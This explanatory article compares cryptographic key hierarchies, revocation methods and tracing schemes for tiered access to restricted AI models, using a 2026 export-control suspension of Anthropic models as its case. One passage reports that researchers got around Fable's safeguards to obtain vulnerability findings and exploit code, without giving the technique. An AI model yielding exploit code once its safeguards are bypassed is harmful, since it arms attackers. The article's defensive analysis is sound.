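Biology customers can now reach code scanning, because 23,205 is 17 × 1,365. They still can't reach cyber, since 3,315 is not a multiple of 1,365. The top tier has to be able to compute biology's new key, and the procedure never lets an old key compute a new one, so the top tier needs a new key too.

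Castiglione and colleagues prove that the scheme remains secure against key recovery through a series of such updates, but the exponents keep growing. At worst, the number of primes in use rises in proportion to the number of classes multiplied by the number of updates, so a provider that reorganises often would eventually want to start again.

The edge-value scheme handles change best. To let biology customers use code scanning, the provider publishes one more value and replaces no keys. Blanton states that no change to the hierarchy affects the secrets users hold. The four earlier schemes in Blanton's comparison also handle additions locally, but deleting a class requires the provider to replace the keys of every class below it.

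Removing a link is harder, because biology customers may have saved the code-scanning key while they were entitled to it. In the version with separate access keys, each tier's access key depends on its secret S and its public label. The provider can give code scanning a new label, and its members then compute a new access key from the secret they already have. The provider also updates the published value for the link from cyber. Biology customers cannot compute the new key, because the old link gave them code scanning's derived values but never its S. An API server then stops accepting the old access key, but an organisation with encrypted files would also have to re-encrypt them.

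The following table shows which tiers' members would need a newly delivered secret after each kind of change.

| Change | Derivation tree | Akl–Taylor, with Castiglione and colleagues' updates | Edge values with separate access keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a tier at the bottom | The new tier | The new tier and every tier above it | The new tier |
| Add a tier at the top | The new tier and every tier below it | The new tier | The new tier |
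| Split a tier in two, with both halves above the same lower tier | Impossible unless one half holds an extra key | The lower tier and every tier that can reach it | The two halves |
| Swap two neighbouring tiers in a chain | Both tiers and every tier below them | At least the promoted tier and every tier above it | None |

These comparisons assume class keys. With customer keys, each customer has a separate small hierarchy, so the provider would have to publish edge values for every customer. If the tiers are only settings in an entitlement record, the provider can make all four changes by editing the record, and nobody needs a new secret.

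### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. Later that month, the US government imposed a condition on both models that Anthropic's tiers could not represent.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order that the company received from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The order required Anthropic to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Other Claude models were unaffected.

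Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. Willison (2026), a software developer, was sending Fable a test message about once a minute. The last reply came shortly before 9:58 pm Eastern, and the next attempt, at 9:59, returned a 404 error with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8.

The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no unusual ability. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration.

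The government's letter gave a broader reason. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The order was legally an export control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access. The firm calls this requirement novel because the Commerce Department had previously advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

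Anthropic cut off Americans too because, according to its 30 June account of the episode, the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". In its 12 June statement, Anthropic had said only that it had to disable the models for all customers "to ensure compliance".

Derived keys would not have supplied the missing information. A provider could create a class for US nationals within each tier, but it would have to verify each person's nationality before issuing the keys. Each credential would also have to belong to one person, whereas an API key typically belongs to an organisation's project and may serve a whole team. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, warning that broad restrictions cause friction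 in teams that rely on foreign staff in engineering, research and security.

Two weeks later, the government replaced the nationality test with a list. In a second letter, dated 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex. The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies.

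The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to roughly 20 government-approved customers, whom it had not named, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

A list of organisations is easy to store in entitlement records, and Anthropic could restore access without checking anyone's passport. It suits a key hierarchy less well, because being on the list is not a rank and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The list also leaves open how organisations get onto it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence and security think tank, asks who sets access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse those left out have.

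The second letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so an organisation on the list could use Mythos, the model with fewer safeguards, but not Fable, the one meant for everybody. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable returned the next day. If Anthropic had placed Fable below Mythos in a key hierarchy, every Mythos key would still have produced a working Fable key while Fable was restricted, and Anthropic would have needed a separate server setting to refuse it.

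## What happens when customers share a tier or a credential?

The government's list of approved organisations was useful only if Anthropic could tell which organisation had sent each request. If everyone in a tier holds the same key, a provider cannot tell which customer sent a request. It may also be wrong about who is behind a request if a customer lends its key, loses it or uses it to serve clients.

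### One key for a whole tier

A class key becomes riskier as its tier gains members. Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview, its first restricted Mythos model, to 40 companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. By June, Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

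Suppose 200 customers shared one class key, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one leaked it would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. Whoever found the key could use that tier and every tier below it, and the provider could not trace the leak to a customer.

With customer keys, each leak exposes only one customer's access, and the provider can trace the misused requests to that customer. The keys don't make leaks rarer, so in this example the provider should still expect about two a year.

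Giving customers different secrets is not enough if those secrets all produce the same class key. *Hierarchical secure key assignment scheme* (Celiktas, Çelikbilek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a geometric design of this type. Each group corresponds to a subspace, such as a plane in three-dimensional space, and each member receives a different basis for it, meaning a set of directions that together span the subspace. Members compute their shared key from the point in the subspace closest to a public vector.

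For example, suppose the plane contains all points whose third coordinate is 0, and the public vector is (3, 5, 7). One member has the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and finds the nearest point in the plane, (3, 5, 0), by adding 3 times the first direction to 5 times the second. Another member has (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and gets the same point by adding 4 times the first to −1 times the second.

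If these members used the shared key to tag API requests, their tags would be indistinguishable. The provider might be able to trace a leaked basis to its owner, unless the leaker mixed the two directions into a new basis for the same plane or passed on only the final key.

Customer keys avoid this but require one extra HMAC per request. If the tiers form a diamond, the provider also needs four edge values per customer. For 200 customers, that is only 800 values, or about 26 kilobytes at 256 bits each.

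Identifying individual people is the larger burden. Anthropic's Red Team tier allows up to 75 users per organisation, so 200 full organisations would have 15,000 users, each needing a new key whenever they joined or lost one. An organisation could derive these keys itself, for example by computing HMAC(blue secret, "user: Alice"). But it could also give Alice's key to Bob, and the provider would record Bob's requests as Alice's.

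### Lost, stolen and resold keys

Collusion resistance doesn't stop a customer from giving away a valid key, and a key hierarchy could make resale easier. A dishonest red customer could derive a blue key, sell it and keep the red key private. The buyer couldn't derive the red key from it, which limits the harm, but the seller would also risk less than if it sold its only key. The provider would still see the seller's customer number on every request made with the blue key.

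Many keys leak by accident. Programmers sometimes leave them in code they publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, up 81% from 2024. The total covers all kinds of AI services, so not every secret would give access to a model. In July 2025, Krebs on Security, a news site, reported that an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency had leaked an API key for xAI, which makes the Grok models.

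Thieves can use a stolen key quickly. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has responded to cases in which attackers put stolen credentials into a resale service within minutes, leading to nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone stopped them. In a case from the security company CrowdStrike, attackers made nearly 200,000 API requests in two minutes (Shivam, 2026, *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*).

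Google's investigators found that some groups break into companies while others pool the stolen AI access and resell it, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* (November 2026). One group ran up more than $100,000 in charges on its victims' accounts.

Resellers can also open accounts themselves and let other people use them, without stealing anything. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models. Anthropic and OpenAI ban the use of their models in China. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) explains that such resellers forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad.

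A relay, or transfer station, is a server that forwards customers' requests through a pool of accounts with AI providers and gives customers keys of its own. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relays from eight days of scanning data and later found more than 80,000. In one cluster hosted in the United States, more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to 304 relays.

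When a relay forwards customers' prompts, the provider sees only the relay, so customer keys would identify the account that the relay used but not the person who wrote the prompt. The provider can still close that account, but a relay with a large pool of accounts can switch to another.

These figures mostly concern ordinary access, which anyone with a suitable account can buy. They show that people share credentials on a large scale, but not how often it happens in vetted tiers, whose members have more to lose.

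The best-known case of this with a restricted model involves Mythos Preview. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, and had used it regularly since. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the report, and the group was reportedly not using the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm the access in that statement.

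According to Bloomberg, one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had guessed the model's location. If the contractor's credential included access to Mythos, a derived-key check would have accepted it like any other valid credential. Otherwise, the check should have refused the group even after they found the model, but an ordinary lookup of the credential's permissions should have done the same.

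### When an approved firm serves clients

A firm may also legitimately use its access on behalf of clients. For example, a security company might investigate break-ins for dozens of hospitals, none of which has its own approval.

By default, Anthropic limits its cyber programme to internal use, meaning work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that wants to serve clients needs a separate approval for each service or product. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements:

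| Arrangement | What the client can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, but not prompt the model or see its raw output | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive security product, but not direct the model or see its raw output | Open to applications for Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | Use any other kind of product, including one that lets clients prompt the model | Not yet available |

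OpenAI bans customers from reselling, proxying or embedding Daybreak, or otherwise giving their own customers access to it. It refers firms with client-facing work to a separate partner programme. Approved users may still test systems they do not own if they have explicit permission. An approved penetration tester could therefore use Daybreak to examine a client's server with the client's consent, but could not give the client a login.

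Derived keys could help a provider keep track of approved services. Suppose Anthropic used such keys and had approved customer 42, the malware-analysis company, to offer incident reports as a managed service. The company could compute a key for that service:

`service key = HMAC(blue secret, "service: incident reports")`

Each request would name the service, and the server would recompute that service's key and check the tag. The provider could then count the service's requests separately, or refuse them if it withdrew approval for that service alone. The company could also derive a key for each hospital, one level further down. A valid tag would then prove that the request came from someone with that hospital's key or a secret above it in the hierarchy.

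This proves delegation, but Anthropic's three categories also depend on who directs the model and who reads the answer. If a hospital employee emails a prompt to the company and an analyst pastes it into a request, the tag is the same as if the analyst had written the prompt. The analyst can also send the model's raw answer back without reviewing it. Encrypting the answer so that only the analyst could open it wouldn't prevent this, because the analyst could still copy the text.

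OpenAI's ban has the same weakness. A server could refuse any request tagged with a client's key, but a firm that wanted to break the rule would use its own key instead.

Technical controls are better at preventing accidents. OpenAI tells firms that serve customers through its API to enable Daybreak only in projects for internal work. That way, a programmer who builds a chatbot in another project can't expose Daybreak by mistake. A firm with derived keys could get the same protection by keeping its blue secret off the chatbot's server.

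Providers need contracts and monitoring to catch deliberate violations. Anthropic asks firms applying to run a managed service to describe who operates the model and what clients receive, and to name a company officer who will sign off. It generally requires firms in the programme to let it retain their data to watch for misuse, although some organisations have an exemption for internal use. A firm that serves clients without approval can lose its place in the programme. A provider might learn from retained prompts that a supposedly internal account was working for dozens of unrelated companies, but it would not learn from them who read the answers.

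### Tracing a leaked key

Pay-television companies faced a similar problem when subscribers copied their keys into pirate decoders. In 1994, the cryptographers Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced traitor tracing, which gives every subscriber a different set of keys so that the company can tell from a pirate decoder whose keys went into it.

In a simple version, the broadcaster makes several rows of keys and gives each subscriber one key from every row. It splits the secret that unlocks a programme into one part per row, and encrypts each part separately under every key in its row. Any subscriber can recover all the parts, and a pirate decoder needs a key from every row to do the same.

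The following example has four rows, each with three keys called A, B and C. Two subscribers combine their keys to build a decoder:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 | Matches with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber 1 | A | B | C | A | 2 |
| Subscriber 2 | B | B | A | C | 3 |
| Pirate decoder | A | B | A | C | |

The broadcaster examines the decoder and accuses subscriber 2, who has the most matches. With only four rows, this accusation would be unsafe because there are only 81 possible sets of keys. Among 200 subscribers, two or three would probably match the decoder exactly by chance.

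More rows and more keys solve this. With 100 rows of 50 keys each, an innocent subscriber would match the decoder in about two rows on average. If two subscribers built it, at least one of them must have supplied 50 or more of its 100 keys. But each subscriber now stores 100 keys, and the broadcaster has to send 5,000 encrypted parts to deliver one secret. In a larger group of traitors, each could supply fewer keys, so the broadcaster has to decide in advance how many traitors to guard against.

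An API provider with customer keys has less need for this machinery, since every request already includes a customer number. If the provider finds a relay selling access to its model, it can buy access, send a distinctive prompt through the relay and see which account the prompt arrives from. It may have to repeat this many times to find all the accounts the relay uses.

Neither method shows how the key leaked. Customer 42 might have sold its key or had it stolen. Tracing also begins only after a leak, and it works only on keys. A television subscriber who records a film and shares the recording gives away no keys to trace, and neither does an API customer who forwards the model's answers.

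### Keys that cannot leave a device

A customer could keep its secret key in a hardware security module, a device that computes tags on request but does not release the key. The module would have to tag every API request, unlike OpenAI's physical security keys, which are used for sign-in.

Keeping the key inside a separate hardware device would be a strong defence against accidental leaks. A programmer can't publish a key that never appears in any file, and a thief who copies the company's hard drives gets nothing that works elsewhere. An intruder who controls a machine connected to the device could still request tags from it, but only while that access lasted.

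The protection conflicts with one of the main advantages of derived keys, which is that a firm can give its second AI agent a weaker key. To do that, the firm has to take the weaker key out of the device, and then anyone can copy it. The firm could instead have the device tag the second agent's requests and refuse to use any tier above blue for them, but the agent would then need a connection to the device.

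Celiktas and colleagues object that tamper-proof hardware is expensive, inconvenient and unsuitable for cloud computing. Cloud companies now rent out hardware security modules, which weakens the last objection. In reviewing earlier work, the same paper describes a more serious problem with a scheme that issued keys for limited periods and relied on a tamper-resistant device to enforce the limits. A flaw in the scheme itself let three or more users defeat it by colluding, despite the device.

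Locking a key in hardware does not prevent resale either, because a reseller can keep the device and sell only the model's answers. For *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (2026), Lenhard contacted a broker who claimed to have an account that could spend $100,000 a day. The buyer received an API endpoint, an address to which their software could send requests, rather than a key.

### Requiring several people to approve

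A firm can also divide control of a key so that no employee can use it alone. Adi Shamir's secret sharing, published in 1979, does this with simple geometry. Suppose the secret is 17. The firm picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 17 + 4x. It gives three managers one point each: (1, 21), (2, 25) and (3, 29).

Any two managers can find the line. The first and third see that y rises by 8 while x rises by 2, so the slope is 4, and subtracting 4 from 21 gives 17. One manager can't, because infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use remainders modulo a large prime, so that one point reveals nothing about the secret. To require three approvals instead of two, the firm would use a parabola.

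Celiktas and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that combines secret sharing with a hierarchy. A user can get a key only with authorisation from people at the same level or higher, and the organisation doesn't have to store the key. They caution that secret sharing may be hard to use when a policy needs approval from several people with different clearances.

Another difficulty is that two managers rebuild the whole key when they combine their points. Whoever controls the computer where they do this could keep a copy and never ask for approval again. An API provider can avoid this by giving two employees separate keys and requiring both to tag the same request. Neither employee ever has the other's key, and the server can refuse a request with only one valid tag.

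Two people could not realistically approve every call an AI agent makes, since an agent may send thousands in an hour. Joint approval is more practical for occasional decisions, such as creating a red key that works for one day. The holder could still lend the key to someone else that day.

Joint approval can stop a single dishonest or careless employee from creating a new key for an outsider, but it can't stop a firm whose managers have agreed to sell access, because they would all approve.

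## How can access be withdrawn?

The provider has to end a firm's access if the firm sells it, or if an honest firm closes its security team or fails a later check. Withdrawing a key is harder than granting one because the provider cannot make a customer forget it. Promotion is simple enough that Crampton covers it in a footnote. The provider gives the customer the higher key, and the customer can compute all the old ones from it. After a demotion, the customer still knows the higher key, so the provider has to make that key useless, which may mean replacing it for everyone else who relies on it.

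The same asymmetry appears in encrypted conferences and broadcasts, where every member of a group shares one key. Wong, Gouda and Lam's *Secure Group Communications Using Key Graphs* describes a server that changes the key whenever somebody joins or leaves. After someone joins, the server needs only two messages to deliver the new key: one to the existing members, encrypted under the old group key, and one to the newcomer. After someone leaves, the server cannot encrypt the new key under the old one, because the person who left still has it. In the simplest design, the server must instead encrypt the new key separately for every remaining member.

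### The cost of one expulsion

Suppose a provider uses class keys in a derivation chain, with a Red Team tier above a Defense tier. The tier names are Anthropic's, but the keys and numbers are invented. Two hundred customers hold the Red Team key, and another 5,000 hold only the Defense key. The provider expels one Red Team customer.

The other 199 Red Team customers need a new key because the expelled customer knows the old one. The expelled customer can also compute the Defense key, so all 5,000 Defense customers need a new one. The provider must therefore deliver 5,199 keys secretly after each expulsion, or about 270,000 a year at one expulsion a week.

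Expelling a Defense customer takes slightly less work. The provider can add a version number to the derivation and compute the new Defense secret as HMAC(Red Team secret, "derive: Defense, version 2"). Red Team customers can compute the new secret themselves once they know the version number, but the provider must send it to each of the remaining 4,999 Defense customers.

The changeover is also awkward because some customers will install the new key within minutes, while others will take days. The provider can either keep accepting the old key until everyone has updated, which lets the expelled customer keep using it, or reject it at once, which cuts off every customer who has not yet updated.

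When each customer has a separate key, the provider can withdraw one customer's access by adding an entry to a deny-list, a list of customers or keys that its servers refuse. Nobody else's key changes. If the provider stores tiers in entitlement records, it changes that customer's record instead.

A server that loses its deny-list will accept keys the provider has withdrawn, whereas a server that checks entitlement records can refuse a request if it cannot find the customer's record. A deny-list also keeps growing, because each entry must stay for as long as the key would otherwise work.

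To replace a customer's keys without expelling the customer, for example after a theft, the provider can include a version number in the input used to derive the customer secret, as in HMAC(root, "customer: 17, version: 2"). It then delivers the new secret to customer 17 alone. Its servers need every customer's current version number, which amounts to a small entitlement record.

### Demotion to a lower tier

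Suppose the provider demotes the Red Team customer to Defense instead of expelling it. Under Crampton's rule, the provider must change the keys that the customer could compute before the move but is not entitled to afterward, which here means only the Red Team key. Similarly, if a customer moves from cyber to biology in a diamond of tiers, the provider must change the cyber key but not the general one, because biology customers are also entitled to general access.

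A pure derivation chain cannot follow this rule. The Defense secret is the output of HMAC under the Red Team secret, so changing the Red Team secret also changes the Defense secret. The provider then has to deliver new keys to 199 Red Team customers, 5,000 Defense customers and the demoted customer. The demotion takes 5,200 deliveries, one more than the expulsion, even though the customer loses less access.

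With edge values, the Defense key is independent of the Red Team key and can stay the same. The provider gives 199 customers a new Red Team secret and publishes a new value for the link from Red Team to Defense. It should also give the demoted customer the Defense tier's own secret, because that customer previously reached the Defense access key through the link and would otherwise lose access the next time the provider changed that key.

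Edge values also reduce the work of expelling a user. Blanton describes two ways to remove one user. In the first, the provider gives new secrets to everyone else in the user's class but changes only the public labels of the classes below, as it does when removing a link. In the example, the provider would have to deliver new secrets to 199 customers, and the 5,000 Defense customers would only have to read a new label.

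Blanton's second method gives each user a separate place in the hierarchy, linked to the classes the user may access. Removing a user then requires no secret deliveries, but the provider must update the published values. In the example, it would publish 5,200 new values: 199 for the links from the remaining Red Team customers to their tier, 5,000 for the links from the Defense customers to theirs, and one for the link between the tiers.

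| Design | Expel one Red Team customer | Demote one Red Team customer to Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Class keys in a derivation chain | 5,199 deliveries | 5,200 deliveries |
| Class keys with edge values, Blanton's first method | 199 deliveries, one new label, one new edge value | 200 deliveries, one new edge value |
| Customer keys | One deny-list entry | One deny-list entry |
| Entitlement records | One changed record | One changed record |

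When a customer is demoted under customer keys, the deny-list entry includes only its Red Team key, so the customer can still derive and use its Defense key.

### Permission changes in real organisations

Garrison and colleagues measured how much work it takes to withdraw access when encryption alone controls who can read files in the cloud. They took access records from six real settings, including a university, a set of firewalls and a US veterans' health system, each with 35 to 493 users. They ran 100 simulated months on each, in which up to 30% of the administrator's changes removed a permission and the rest added one.

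In one design, users belong to roles, and each role has a key that decrypts the keys to its files. Removing a user from a role takes one encryption for each remaining member. Each file the role can open also requires one encryption for each stored version and one for each role with access to it. If 20 members remain and the role can open 300 files, each with one version and two roles, the removal takes 20 + 300 × (1 + 2) = 920 encryptions.

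In the simulations, removing one user from a role required hundreds or thousands of encryptions on average. Even when only 5–10% of the changes were removals, there were often thousands of encryptions a month. In the two firewall datasets whose roles had the most users and permissions, removals forced the administrator to change the average file's key several times a month.

A removal usually took more than about 2 seconds of computing time on a workstation, and for some datasets often more than 20. Garrison and colleagues acknowledge that this is not enormous, but these times exclude communication, storage and the problems of many people working at once. They also deliberately chose a design that needs little computation, so stricter designs would need more.

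One way they reduce the work is lazy re-encryption, which Crampton also recommends for key hierarchies. When someone leaves, the organisation waits until a file next changes before encrypting it under the new key. This exposes little, since the person who left could already have copied the old version. Re-encrypting immediately would have increased the total number of file encryptions by 63% in one of the simulated settings, though by less than 1% at the university.

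An API has no stored files to re-encrypt, so it avoids most of this work. But it cannot use the lazy method, because each request produces new output and an expelled customer can keep making requests until the provider stops accepting the old key.

Garrison and colleagues found that encryption works well while an organisation only adds users and permissions, but takes much more computation once it removes them. One remedy they suggest is a server inside the organisation that checks each request and decrypts files for authorised readers, which would need only fast symmetric encryption. In *Crypt-DAC*, Qi and Zheng (2017) propose a system in which the cloud company updates the encrypted files after each removal. Both remedies save work by having a server do more, and an AI provider already has such a server.

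Key hierarchies can add to the delay in withdrawing access. *Adaptive Cryptographic Access Control for Dynamic Data Sharing Environments* (Kayem, 2008) criticises schemes that replace keys and re-encrypt data throughout the hierarchy whenever membership changes. Kayem's alternative monitors how often keys change and prepares new keys and encrypted copies in advance. This shortens the wait, but the organisation has to store the extra copies.

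### Replacing a shared key with fewer messages

A provider that does share class keys can avoid encrypting each new key thousands of times by using a method now called a logical key tree. Wong and colleagues describe this method, as does *Key Management for Multicast*, by Wallner, Harder and Agee (1999) of the US National Security Agency.

The server places the customers at the bottom of a tree and assigns a key to every branching point. Each customer holds its own key and every key on the path up to and including the top key, which the whole group shares. Unlike the keys in a derivation tree, these keys are random, and none can be computed from another.

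Wallner and colleagues work through an example with 16 users. User 11 has a private key and four others: F, shared with user 12; K, shared with users 9, 10 and 12; N, shared with all of users 9 to 16; and O, shared with everyone. To remove user 11, the server replaces those four keys from the bottom up:

| New key | Who needs it | The server encrypts it under |
|---|---|---|
| F | User 12 | User 12's private key |
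| K | Users 9, 10 and 12 | The new F, and the key that users 9 and 10 share |
| N | Users 9, 10 and 12 to 16 | The new K, and the key that users 13 to 16 share |
| O | All 15 remaining users | The new N, and the key that users 1 to 8 share |

This takes seven messages instead of 15. User 11 cannot read any of them, because each uses either a new key or one that user 11 never had. A tree with two branches at each point needs about 2·log2 n messages for n users, or 21 for a group of 2,048 and 33 for a group of 131,072. The drawback is storage, since each user in the group of 2,048 holds 12 keys.

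In the example with 5,200 customers, the provider could build one tree for each tier. Replacing the Red Team key would take at most 15 messages. The expelled customer could compute the Defense tier's shared key but never had the keys further down the Defense tree, so the provider could send the new Defense key in two messages, one for each half of that tree. This would reduce the total from 5,199 encrypted messages to at most 17.

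The tree reduces the server's work, but those 17 messages still have to reach 5,199 customers, all of whom have to install a new key. A customer that misses a message may be unable to read the next one.

Wong and colleagues built a key server and tested it with up to 8,192 simulated clients. Its processing time grew in proportion to the logarithm of the group's size, and trees with about four branches at each point worked best. In *Batch Rekeying for Secure Group Communications*, Li, Yang and colleagues propose handling several departures together, which can save the server more work. For an AI tier, batching would let an expelled customer keep its access until the next batch.

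Wallner and colleagues considered having every recipient check each message's sender against a list of current members instead of replacing the key, but rejected this as impractical. In a group conference, a thousand recipients might each need an up-to-date list, whereas an API's only recipient is the provider, which already keeps the list.

### Receivers that cannot update their keys

Key trees work only if customers can receive and store new keys. A disc player may never connect to a network, so it has to keep using the keys installed at the factory. Naor, Naor and Lotspiech designed a form of broadcast encryption for such devices in *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers*. Each broadcast or disc begins with a header containing the key to the content, encrypted so that only devices whose access hasn't been revoked can recover it.

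Suppose a broadcaster has eight players, numbered 1 to 8, and wants to exclude player 3. With a simple tree of keys, the broadcaster encrypts the content key three times, once for player 4, once for players 1 and 2, and once for players 5 to 8. The improved method, subset difference, has a key for "everyone except player 3", so one encryption is enough. To exclude players 3 and 6, the broadcaster uses one key for "players 1 to 4 except 3" and another for "players 5 to 8 except 6".

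Excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 encryptions, however many players there are. In simulations, the average was about 1.25r.

Each player belongs to too many of these subsets to store a key for each. Naor and colleagues solve this with a derivation tree. The broadcaster picks a random label for the top of the tree and uses a pseudorandom function to compute the labels below it, down to one for each player. The key for "everyone except player 3" is derived from player 3's label, which player 3 never receives. Player 3 receives the labels for player 4, for players 1 and 2, and for players 5 to 8, from which it can compute every player's label except its own.

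Repeating this for the smaller groups gives each of the eight players seven stored values. An AI provider using the method to distribute a class key to its 5,200 customers would need a tree with 8,192 places, and each customer would store 92 values. After 50 expulsions, each announcement of a new key would contain at most 99 encrypted copies of it. However, API customers are online and can ask for a new key, so the method is much more useful for discs. Naor and colleagues estimated that on DVD-Audio discs, which reserve 3 megabytes for the header, the method could exclude 250,000 devices, compared with about 10,000 under the system then in use.

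### Revoking keys on film discs

AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, uses subset difference and has been deployed in millions of homes. A player uses its device keys to recover each disc's key from a header on the disc. When somebody extracts a player's keys, the licensing body can publish a new header that excludes those keys.

By April 2007, people had extracted keys from PC software players, including Corel's WinDVD. According to Princeton CITP's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), these keys could decrypt every disc sold until then. The licensing body could have blacklisted the keys immediately, but this would also have stopped law-abiding customers from playing discs with the same software.

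The body, AACS LA, first had customers download an update containing new keys. Information about the expired keys would come later, on new film discs, so that manufacturers could check that customers had updated before the old software stopped working. The delay gave customers time to update, but it also gave anyone with the extracted keys more time to use them.

The software players' keys had the same weakness as class keys. Jon Healey of the *Los Angeles Times*, quoted by the digital rights group EFF, called the revocation "a blunt instrument" because it affected everyone using the software, whether or not they had copied films. Hardware players' keys worked more like customer keys. According to the trade site CDRinfo, Michael Ayers, a spokesperson for the licensing body, told reporters that each hardware player had a unique set of keys, which the body could revoke without affecting any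 other player.

Replacing the keys did not stop the attacks. The new headers excluded old keys but did not fix the players that leaked them. CDRinfo reported that instructions for getting around the updated WinDVD had already appeared online. A June forum post in *AACS LA talks about cracked keys* (DVDBack23, 2007) reported that Slysoft, which sold disc-copying software, had broken discs with the new header a week before they went on sale.

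New headers also could not protect discs already in people's homes, because the extracted keys could still decrypt them. An API provider has more control, since an old key gives no access once the server refuses it. But the provider cannot take back an exploit that its model has already written for a customer.

### Keys that expire

Another way to withdraw a key is to let it expire. With time-bound keys, the provider divides time into periods and uses a different key in each. Blanton notes that a service with daily keys will need thousands of them over a few years, so a subscriber should be able to compute the keys for a whole subscription from only a few stored ones.

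A derivation tree can limit a customer's access to a range of days. In a tree covering eight days, the top key produces one key for days 1–4 and another for days 5–8, and so on down to single days. A customer approved for days 3 to 8 needs only the keys for days 3–4 and days 5–8. It can compute the six daily keys from these without contacting the provider, but it cannot compute the keys for days 1 and 2.

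If the provider expels the customer on day 4, the customer can still compute the keys for days 5 to 8. The provider cannot recall those keys, so it has to put the customer on a deny-list or, if the daily keys are class keys, replace the remaining ones for everyone. Expiry therefore limits how long a withdrawn key works only if the provider hands out keys for short periods.

Replacing keys more often means more deliveries. For 5,200 customers, yearly keys take 5,200 deliveries a year, but an expelled customer might keep its access for almost 12 months. Daily keys reduce that to a day at most and take about 1.9 million deliveries a year, an average of one every 17 seconds, which an automated service can easily manage. Even keys that lasted ten minutes would take only about nine deliveries a second.

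Expiry also stops a deny-list from growing forever. If keys last one day, the provider can delete each entry after a day, as long as it does not renew the customer's key.

### Withdrawal at Anthropic and OpenAI

Workload Identity Federation, which Anthropic recommends in place of API keys, uses tokens that expire within minutes, after which the customer's program has to request another. Anthropic ties each program to a service account, which is an account for software instead of a person, and the account's roles limit what the token can do. Anthropic also logs every token exchange, so the customer can see which program received a token and when.

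A customer can cut off one program by stopping their identity provider from confirming the program's identity, or by removing the rule that links the program to a service account. Either step prevents the program from renewing its token, but its current token could keep working for a few more minutes unless Anthropic's servers also check for the change on each request.

Short-lived tokens help only where customers use them. Outside its cyber programme, Anthropic lets customers keep using ordinary API keys alongside federation so that they can switch one program at a time. An organisation partway through the switch may still have keys that work until someone disables them.

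Changing an entitlement record also takes time. OpenAI warns that changes to a project's Daybreak access can take up to 15 minutes to reach all the systems that enforce them. If the same delay applies when an owner switches Red off, a thief with the project's key might keep access for up to 15 more minutes. In the theft that CrowdStrike described, attackers sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At that rate, a thief could send about 1.5 million in 15 minutes if no other limit stopped them.

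Derived keys would not remove this delay. A deny-list entry or a new version number also has to reach every server that checks keys, and until it does, some servers will accept the old key. A provider can shorten the delay by having servers check a central database on every request, but the servers then depend on a connection to it.

Providers also withdraw access for reasons other than leaked keys. OpenAI found a technical fault in its identity checks and removed Daybreak Blue from the individual accounts affected. It invited those users to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. If Blue had used a class key in a derivation chain, OpenAI would have had to issue new keys to every other Blue customer to correct the mistake.

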